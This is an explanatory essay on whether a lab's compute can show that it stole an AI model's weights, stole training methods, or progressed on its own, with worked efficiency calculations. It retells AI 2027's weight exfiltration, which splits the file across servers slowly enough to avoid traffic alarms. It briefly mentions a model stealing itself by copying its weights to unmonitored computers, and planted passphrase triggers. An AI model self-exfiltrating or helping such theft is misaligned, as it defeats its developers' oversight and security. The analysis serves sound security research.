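# Telling stolen AI model weights from stolen methods by the compute a lab has used

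## What can be taken from an AI lab, and how training compute is counted

AI companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. People in the field call this computing power compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so outsiders often judge from a lab's chips how good its models ought to be. The judgement sometimes fails. Suppose that a lab with a tenth of the leader's chips releases a model almost as good as the leader's. Three explanations would account for it:

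1. The rival stole the leader's finished model.
2. The rival stole the leader's methods, meaning its know-how for designing and training models, and trained a model of its own with them.
3. The rival progressed by itself, from published research and its own experiments, and learned to do more with fewer chips.

A dispute of this kind is under way. In July 2026 the bank UBS estimated that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, as Li (2026) reported in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*. The gap in compute could be smaller, because Li attributes the low cost partly to cheap electricity and data centres. Two months after the estimate, the FBI and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer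 tokens*, the agencies claimed that this practice had let DeepSeek, one of the six, understate its training cost as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The agencies' claim is compatible with that of Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who told Osmonbekov that US limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese labs to find much more efficient ways of computing attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of a text to the others.

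### What a lab has that is worth stealing

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) divided an AI lab's secrets into the models themselves and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and together they hold what the model has learned. M4, which the Chinese lab MiniMax unveiled in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). At one or two bytes per weight, the file would be 2.7 to 5.5 terabytes, in line with Toner's estimate of several terabytes for the leading models. She judges that getting such a file out of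 a company is not trivial but possible. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the file and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. MiniMax says it hopes to publish M4's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers that they or their partners control, and customers only send requests and receive answers. A rival can get the weights of a closed model like these only through theft or a leak.

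Methods, which Toner calls algorithmic secrets, include the architecture (the layout of the model), the recipe of training steps, practical know-how and untried research ideas. Toner told the senators that a method is often just a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry methods in their heads from one employer or country to the next. For example, DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that a smaller model trained on more text does better for the same compute. DeepMind published this finding, but if it had kept it secret, one overheard sentence would have been enough to give it away.

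Toner's other two categories, training data and hardware, matter less here. Training data includes collections of trillions of words, as well as examples that experts write by hand. A thief who takes a dataset still has to train a model on it, so a stolen dataset affects the compute count much as a stolen method does. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, which are of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories, and most of those belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

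*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, says that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, adjust it with a little further training and profit from it without doing any research. In an earlier study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) listed only two things the thief must supply: the compute to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. A stolen method gives what the 2026 report calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models.

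Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. A rival that had stolen this technique before researchers published it would have had no new model to release, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

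In practice the two kinds of theft overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods behind it, so a thief who takes the weights may learn something about how to build the next model. Methods also differ in how visible they are. A subtle training trick may leave no outward sign, while rivals could copy the general idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, by watching such models in use. Whether a lab stole a method or discovered it independently is therefore less clear-cut than whether it has a copy of the weights.

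### Training compute and inference compute

Labs measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. The guide *Estimation* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives two ways to work out this number.

The first starts from the hardware. OpenAI reported that it had trained ImageGPT, an early image generator, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100 chips. A V100 can do 125 trillion FLOP a second at its peak. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so Epoch AI assumed that they reached 30% of the peak:

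2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The second way to count training compute starts from the model. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two FLOP per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts. M4 uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion weights. If MiniMax had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (a figure invented for this example), the run would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting all the weights would give a figure about 40 times too high.

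Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model. By the same rule, M4 needs about 130 billion FLOP for each token it produces, so the imaginary training run would have used as much compute as generating 90 trillion tokens. A company that serves millions of customers needs many chips for inference, but someone running a stolen model for a small group of users needs very few compared with the lab that trained it.

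Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, which makes it able to write fluently. Post-training covers everything after that, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason through problems or refuse dangerous requests. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, put pretraining at 90 to 99% of total training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. That share has since fallen, and a FLOP of post-training can improve a model much more than a FLOP of pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. Gains like this depend on a strong pretrained model. Still, two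 models with nearly the same total training compute can differ widely in what they can do, so a surprising score by itself is weak evidence of theft.

### Effective compute

A FLOP count leaves out how efficient the training methods are, so researchers also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by that efficiency. If one lab uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and another uses 10²⁵ with methods that need a tenth as many FLOP for the same result, their effective compute is equal.

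Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. More compute accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better methods for the remaining factor of 25. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months. To match the leader's model, the rival with a tenth of the chips would need methods about 27 months ahead of those used to train it. That is a smaller lead over current methods if the leader trained the model a year or more ago.

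A sum like that needs care. Effective compute always refers to a chosen measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes clear, and a method that halves the compute needed on one measure may save less on another. A method's value can also change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function, f(C): if training with the old method takes compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). One multiplier describes the method at every scale only if f is constant. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one. It also cautions that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible, in which case a rival following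 a leader gains more from them than the leader does.

### How good the numbers are

Comparing a rival with a leader requires knowing the compute of both, but companies with closed models usually do not publish theirs, so the available figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades. It expects 90% of true values to lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. If the leader's figure could be off by a factor of 31, an apparent tenfold gap could be no gap at all, or a gap of several hundredfold.

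When there are not even second-hand reports of a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the compute used by other models with similar test scores. It did this for 11 models in a study of Chinese compute, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are useless for judging theft because Epoch AI derives them by assuming that a model's score shows its compute, and theft is suspected only when a score and a stock of chips do not match. Epoch AI excludes them from any analysis that compares compute with benchmarks.

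Published figures can also mislead because they may cover only part of the spending. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers the final training run of its V3 model and, as DeepSeek stated, excludes earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it with an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Both figures may be correct. Comparing one lab's final run with another lab's whole budget makes the first lab look much more efficient than it is. A rival's apparent efficiency should instead be measured by comparing the compute of its final run with that of another lab's final run, after allowing for model quality.

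### Distillation and undeclared chips

Two other practices can make a lab look as if it stole a model or a method. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its small, fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Distillation is disputed when a lab puts millions of questions to a competitor's closed model and trains on the answers.

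Distillation gives the student's developer training data. It is neither of the two kinds of theft, because the developer never holds the teacher's weights and the teacher's answers do not disclose the recipe its makers used to train it. Toner told the Senate that distillation can only be one part of a larger training process and cannot be used to steal a whole model, since the developer still has to build and train the student. American companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service. Toner added that if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, it might count as improper acquisition of trade secrets.

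Distillation distorts the count of compute because the total usually includes only the student's own training run, not the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early Google language model, with 3% of the compute used to train the original. DistilBERT learned from BERT's internal probability scores, which the makers of closed models generally don't release in full, so an outside distiller would probably save less compute. How much Chinese labs have gained from distillation is uncertain. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and the October 2026 allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had trained on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rest largely on anonymous sources, as IBTimes UK noted in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

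The other practice is the use of undeclared chips, which outsiders leave out of their estimates of a lab's compute. A lab may smuggle chips in or rent them in another country, which can be legal. If it trained on ten times as many chips as outsiders knew of, its model would look ten times more efficient than it was, even if the lab had stolen no weights or methods. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, called it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting chips to Chinese customers. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in late 2026, and Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, then reportedly postponed its releases for lack of advanced chips. If that report is right, estimates that counted only the chips inside China had been too low.

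## What stolen weights predict in theory

A lab that has stolen a model's weights, like a lab with undeclared chips, seems to get more out of its compute than it should. With stolen weights, this happens because another company supplied the compute for training. The size of the apparent gain depends on how much compute the lab still has to use for pretraining, post-training and inference.

### The thief's compute, step by step

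The thief pays nothing for pretraining, because the victim has already done it. RAND's 2024 study of weight security cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the study's first author, put the thief's saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He thought the real saving was probably a lot larger, since such figures leave out talent and infrastructure. The thief also doesn't have to collect training data, which for GPT-4 reportedly came to more than ten terabytes.

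Post-training is optional if the thief takes the version that the victim sells to customers, because the victim has done this work too. The thief might still want to train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, which takes little compute. A thief who takes a half-finished version has to complete the post-training, which can take substantial compute for a reasoning model.

Inference is the only use of compute that a thief can't avoid. If training a model the size of MiniMax's M4 took as much compute as generating 90 trillion tokens, a research group generating a billion tokens a day would take about 250 years to use that much compute on inference. A public service generating a trillion tokens a day would take 90 days. The thief also needs enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, including the weights that a given token doesn't use. At one byte per weight, a single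 copy of M4 would need at least 28 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each.

A lab that steals weights doesn't have to train the model, so its apparent efficiency is very high. Apparent efficiency is the compute the leading lab would need, with its current methods, to match the rival's model, divided by the compute the rival used. A thief that used 1% of the victim's compute to adjust the model would have an apparent efficiency of about 100 just after the theft. The less compute it used, the higher the ratio would be, without limit.

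However, outsiders see only the thief's chips and what it says about them, not how much compute it used. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 300 trillion FLOP a second. If it claims to have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would have taken 77 days, which is believable. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken more than ten years. The chip count can therefore expose a false claim only if the stolen model took far more compute than the thief's chips could have supplied.

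### A sudden gain with a ceiling

A lab that steals a stronger model's weights jumps from the capability its own chips and methods have produced to the victim's as soon as its engineers get the stolen model running. A convenient measure of the jump is the capability lag, which is how long ago the leading lab had a model as strong as the rival's is now. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models of late 2026 scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. A Chinese lab that stole the newest American model would cut that lag to almost nothing in the time it took to set the model up.

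Companies keep updating their models, so a stolen model also matches one particular version of the victim's. Its scores should agree with that version's on each test, and its knowledge should end at the same date. A rival that trained its own model might reach the same average score, but probably with different strengths and weaknesses. Models trained on much the same public text share many failures, so only a very close match is good evidence of theft.

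Stolen weights do not improve without further training. The thief can get somewhat better results by letting the model work longer on each problem or by writing better software around it, such as tools for searching and running code. But stealing the weights does not give the thief the victim's software or the chips needed for long reasoning, so a thief who is short of chips may well get lower scores than the victim published.

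Stealing a model's weights does not reduce the number of chips a lab needs to run it, because the stolen model is as large as the original. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with limited total compute can still concentrate enough of it on a few projects to train competitive models, but is limited in how many companies it can support at the frontier and how widely it can deploy their models. Theft helps a lab serve hundreds of millions of people only by freeing the chips it would have used for training. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

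The thief could distil the model into a smaller one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a report of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes distillation as a way to keep selected skills in a system that costs less to run, but not to reproduce everything a leading model can do. The smaller model would also no longer closely match the victim's version.

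### Building on the stolen model

A thief with spare chips can keep training the stolen weights, which raises the ceiling, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the victim used compute C and the thief adds a tenth of C with equally good methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year and that better methods add a further threefold gain, so the leader's effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. By this crude count, the leader matches the thief's 10% gain in about 13 days. This count undervalues post-training, where a little compute can achieve a lot, so a thief with good reinforcement learning methods could improve on the victim's version in particular skills such as mathematics.

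The thief can also use the stolen model to write training data for a model of its own design, which would share no weights with the victim's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a lab distilling through a paid account generates its data on American infrastructure, whereas the weight thief has to supply the compute itself. Generating a trillion tokens with the M4-sized model would take only about 1% of the compute of the imaginary training run. In return, the thief gets the model's full probability scores for every word, and nobody can cut off its access.

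The third use is research. In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee says he thinks a model that its maker has not yet released is worth stealing if it speeds up AI research a great deal. He imagines a future OpenAI model, used only inside the company, that makes research go five times as fast. In AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors attribute about half of current AI progress to better methods and the rest to more compute. Faster research speeds up only the work on methods, so a model like the one Banerjee imagines would make overall progress about three times as fast.

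The victim has the same model, however, and usually more chips to run it and to test its ideas. Before the theft, the victim was progressing three times as fast as the thief. Afterwards, the thief can at best match the victim's speed until the victim finishes its next model.

### Why the gain fades

Suppose that a lab with a lag of six and a half months steals the leader's newest model and changes nothing in it. The leader keeps moving, so after one month the stolen model is one month behind, and after two months it is two months behind. Meanwhile the thief's own researchers continue as before, always six and a half months behind the leader. After t months, the thief's lag is

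the smaller of t and 6.5 months.

The advantage from stolen weights lasts six and a half months after the theft, until the thief's own model is as good as the stolen one. If the stolen model was already three months old, the advantage lasts only three and a half months.

The compute that the theft saved also loses value over time. If methods improve threefold a year, anyone with up-to-date methods can train an equally good model with a third of the original compute after one year and a ninth after two. The lasting benefit is anything the thief learned by using the model, such as new training methods that its researchers found with the model's help.

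A lab that stole a new model every three months could keep its lag between zero and three months indefinitely. Whether it could steal that often is disputed. Banerjee notes that the victim would probably tighten its security after the first theft, which might leave the thief with a single attempt, but he would not be surprised by many thefts, because security is hard. There would be time for a second theft if *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, is right that a top-priority government effort would need about twelve months to raise a company's weight security from a level that stops criminal gangs to one that stops the most capable states.

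### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027 forecasts such a theft. The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese hackers can probably steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once. China's leaders could take the current model, Agent-1, which would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster, or wait for a better one and risk that OpenBrain improves its defences first. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2. OpenBrain has kept this model for its own use, and it triples the pace of OpenBrain's research on methods.

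Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe attackers using an insider's credentials to copy the weights file, about three terabytes, in pieces from some 25 servers. Each server sends out roughly 100 gigabytes at just under a gigabyte a second, slowly enough to avoid a conspicuous spike in traffic, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. But a monitoring system still detects the theft. Dean likewise expected the US government to learn of such a theft within a month.

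The scenario's later events agree with the account above. By August 2027 DeepCent has post-trained the stolen model and put it in service, but DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute, and has to train its own models from then on. It is two months behind, down from six, but OpenBrain's AI systems by then speed up research on methods by a factor of 10 to 25, so those two months contain 20 to 50 months of research at the old human pace.

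The forecast is for early 2027, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors present the scenario as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates somewhat later. Two of their starting assumptions can already be compared with estimates from late 2026. The lag of about six months is close to the later estimates, but the split of compute is not. The scenario gives American companies 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China 10%, a ratio of 7 to 1, while 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 to 1. If the two ratios count the same things, a real DeepCent would get even less out of the stolen model than in the scenario.

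Dean's supplement also understates how much larger weights are than methods. He compared 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of methods a month, a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes a lab produces in that time, and called the difference about a million-fold. His figures give a ratio of two billion, since 2 terabytes is 2 trillion bytes and a kilobyte is a thousand. The error does not weaken his argument that methods are much easier to smuggle out than weights. A ratio of a million would fit a larger secret of about 2 megabytes, or 50,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line. Secrets of about that size exist, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention complete training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines.

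### Do weights give away methods?

A method can be described in a kilobyte, so a thief who can get terabytes of weights out of a guarded data centre can presumably get methods out of an office too. Banerjee suspects that a successful weight thief has usually stolen many of the victim's methods already. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese intelligence collects methods for years before it takes Agent-2. What the weights reveal by themselves still matters, because it determines whether a thief who has only the file can build better models later.

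Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture but not much else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar claim when they say weights can disclose some methods, since their definition of a method includes architecture. The file contains large tables of numbers, and their shapes show how many layers the model has, how wide the layers are and how the designers divided up the work between them. This information can be valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, among the most transformative insights in the field. But Nevo said in his interview that a thief cannot always infer the architecture exactly from the weights. A reader of Banerjee's post added that much depends on the format, since a bare list of numbers is hard to interpret, while a file saved as a complete software object may reveal the design.

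The weights do not directly reveal the training recipe, including which texts the lab used and in what proportions, how long each stage lasted, and which experiments failed. Knowing these details would let a thief train its next model with less compute.

Banerjee allows for an exception if a lab trained the model on its own internal documents, or if the model keeps learning while it works in the lab. The thief could then ask the model how the lab trains models. The reader doubted this, arguing that current models cannot describe the methods used to train them and that the information is probably not in their training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. The second-lowest of their five security levels, which they regard as ordinary good practice, includes control over the use of methods as training data.

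On balance, Banerjee is right about most of what reduces the compute needed for training, at least for a model that has not learned from its maker's internal documents. A thief with only the weights will probably run the victim's model at once and might copy its layout later, but probably won't suddenly become much better at training models.

### Inherited quirks and hidden models

Training leaves more in the weights than the developer intended. A model may overuse a certain phrase, give an odd answer to a rare string of characters, or name its maker when asked who built it. These peculiarities are stored in the same weights as the model's abilities, so a lab that steals the weights gets both. An inherited quirk is an odd behaviour or internal regularity that a model has because it was built from another model's weights. The lab can train away the quirks it notices, such as the maker's name,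 but it has no list of the others.

A developer can also plant a quirk on purpose. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If a rival then publishes a suspicious model or sells access to it, the developer can enter the passphrase and look for that response. This is a simple lineage test, which checks whether one model's weights came from another's. Experiments have to determine how well such tests survive further training.

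All such tests need a model to examine, and a careful thief would not provide one. In a post he calls hastily written, Banerjee considers several motives for stealing weights, only two of which would lead the thief to give the public access to the model. The first is profit, but he thinks selling access would fail because a country such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The second is ideology, since activists who believe all models should be open might publish the weights. He thinks a state is unlikely to do this because it would face diplomatic consequences once the world knew what it had done.

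The remaining motives give a thief reason for secrecy. A thief might strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, or sell the file to another government, although Banerjee doubts that many would pay $100 million or more when open-weight models are only a few months behind. The thief might also want an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Banerjee includes the case in which a model steals itself by copying its weights to computers that its developer does not monitor. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* similarly describes unreleased models as especially valuable targets for China, and military and cyber operations as their likely use.

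The lack of a public copy is weak evidence that nobody stole a model. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a lab let only its own researchers use a stolen model, the only visible result might be that its next model was better than its chips would suggest. That model would have different weights, and it probably would not share the stolen model's quirks unless the lab had trained it on the stolen model's outputs. To outsiders, it would look like the work of a lab that had stolen methods or found better ones by itself.

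## What stolen methods and independent work predict in theory

A lab that steals methods still has to train its own models, as an independent lab does, but a lab that steals weights does not. The compute a lab has used can therefore sometimes help tell stolen weights from the other two cases, but it is much worse for telling stolen methods from independent work.

### The limit on apparent efficiency

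A lab's effective compute is C × E, where C is its training compute and E is the efficiency of its methods. Only ratios of E matter, so we can set E = 1 for the leader's current methods. A lab whose methods need three times as many FLOP for the same result has E = 1/3.

The leader, whose E is 1, would need C × E FLOP to match a model that the rival trained itself with C. For the rival's apparent efficiency, A, this gives

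A = (C × E) ÷ C = E

so A depends on the rival's methods and not on how many chips it has.

A thief that uses only the victim's methods cannot have an A above 1, because the victim could train the same model by following the same recipe with the same compute. An independent lab that relies on published methods will be below 1 as long as the leader keeps its newest methods secret.

With stolen weights, the C's don't cancel. If the victim spent 10²⁷ FLOP on the model and the thief spent 10²⁴ adjusting it, A is about 1,000, no matter how poor the thief's own methods are.

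The limit of 1 holds even when a method's value depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. A small lab that stole the transformer would therefore gain less than a large one. But a large lab that trained an equally small model would get the same saving, so A would still be 1.

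The limit of 1 assumes that the thief stole from only one lab and made no improvements of its own. If the thief had also found a trick that halves the compute needed, and the victim didn't know it, A could reach 2. A lab that stole from several leaders might also pass 1, because no single victim would have had all the methods it combined.

### What a methods thief still has to supply

Stolen methods usually help only the next model a lab trains. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a lab that understood a competitor's innovations on the day of release would still need a new training run, of perhaps three months, to produce a model that used them. At the fifteenfold yearly growth implied by the estimates of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leader's effective compute nearly doubles in those three months.

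Post-training methods can work faster, because a thief can apply them to a model it has already pretrained. That model could then improve suddenly for little extra compute, much as if the thief had stolen weights. The thief's own pretrained model still limits the improvement, and A stays at or below 1 if outsiders count the compute for pretraining as well as for the new stage. Methods for running models efficiently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count as worth stealing, let a lab serve more customers with the same chips and may not affect A at all.

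Chips matter because E multiplies C. Suppose two labs steal all the leader's methods when the leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP. A lab that can train with 10²⁴ FLOP ends up about 31 months behind the leader, and one that can train with 5 × 10²⁶ ends up about 3 months behind. If methods improve threefold a year and the labs had used year-old methods instead, they would have been about 36 and 8 months behind. The theft saves each lab about five months, but only the larger one gets a model that competes with the leader's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without enough compute might instead sell what it stole to someone who has enough.

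The thief also needs data and people who can make the methods work. Epoch AI thinks most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and text written by other models. It estimates that Surge AI, which sells training data, has more than a billion dollars in revenue. A thief that learns how the leader filters its text can do the same, but if the recipe depends on exercises written by thousands of paid experts, the thief has to steal those too or pay for its own. If a thief captures only half of a threefold gain, measured on a log scale, its A is 0.58 (the square root of one third) instead of 1.

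Some of the benefit of stolen methods does not appear in A. According to Epoch AI, labs use most of their compute for experiments, and a thief who knows which experiments failed can skip them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues included knowledge of what does not work when they classified their experts' remarks about methods. If a lab had been using three FLOP on experiments for every FLOP in its final run, and the theft made all of those experiments unnecessary, it could make its final run four times as large. This would raise C and leave E unchanged. Outsiders who could see how the lab used its chips would see an unusually large share going to its final runs.

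### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show how the three explanations differ. The leader trains its newest model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rival has 10²⁶ FLOP to spend. Published methods are a year behind the leader's. Methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Both models are finished at the same time, and the thieves copy perfectly.

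An independent rival that uses published methods has E = 1/3. Its model has an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁵, 30 times less than the leader's. To turn a gap into a lag, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of yearly growth:

12 months × log 30 ÷ log 15 ≈ 15 months

A rival with the leader's methods has E = 1, so its gap comes only from the tenfold difference in chips and is about 10 months. A rival with the leader's weights has no gap. It spends 10²⁴ FLOP on post-training and keeps the rest of its compute for other uses.

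A year later, both labs have five times the compute. The leader uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with methods three times as efficient, equivalent to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with its first-year methods. The independent rival uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods the leader used a year earlier.

| | Best model, year one | A | Gap, year one | Best model, year two | Gap, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10²⁷ | 1 | none | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | none |
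| Independent work | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.33 | 30-fold (15 months) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 30-fold (15 months) |
| Methods, continued access | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10-fold (10 months) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 10-fold (10 months) |
| Methods, stolen once | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10-fold (10 months) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 30-fold (15 months) |
| Weights, stolen once | 10²⁷ | 1,000 | none | 10²⁷ | 15-fold (12 months) |

The weight thief has the same chips and published methods as the independent lab, so it can train a new model with an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁶, half that of the model it stole. It would do better to keep using the stolen model until its own models overtake that one, about 15 months after the theft. Meanwhile, the stolen model's A falls from 1,000 to about 330, because the leader could now match that model with 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by using its new methods.

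The weight thief could also spend all of its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on training the stolen model further. If the new compute added fully to the old, the result would be 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the gap 10-fold, the same as for a lab with continued access to methods. The result would probably be worse, because the model's size suited the victim's original run, and a model of fixed size gains less and less from more text.

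A lab that steals all the leader's methods once has no advantage over the independent lab after a year, because those methods are public by then. After the first year in this example, continued access to methods helps a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips more than a single theft of weights does, but a thief with a thousandth of the leader's chips would still be better off with the weights.

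### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold, and a study of open-model prices found about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware.

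More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's score S depends on its training compute F like this:

S = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because Meta had trained several sizes of each generation with one recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, with a plausible range of 1 to 50. For the models with the best methods at each date, the factor was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

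The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on risks from advanced AI, published an even higher estimate in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed had fallen. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave about 60-fold, but it depends heavily on outliers, because the rates for single levels ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's essay on software progress, which reviews these studies and others, gives a guess of 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50.

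The table repeats the first year of the example with faster rates, keeping the one-year delay before methods become public.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A, independent work | Gap, independent work | Gap, stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.33 | 30-fold (15 months) | 10-fold (10 months) |
| 6-fold | 0.17 | 60-fold (14 months) | 10-fold (8 months) |
| 9-fold | 0.11 | 90-fold (14 months) | 10-fold (7 months) |
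| 20-fold | 0.05 | 200-fold (14 months) | 10-fold (6 months) |

The independent lab's lag barely changes across these rates. It is always 12 months plus the time the leader takes to double its effective compute. The methods thief's lag shrinks as methods improve faster, because its tenfold shortage of chips then equals fewer months of the leader's growth. Stolen methods therefore shorten the lag by about five months at the slowest rate and about eight at the fastest. The weight thief has no gap at any rate, and its A is still about 1,000.

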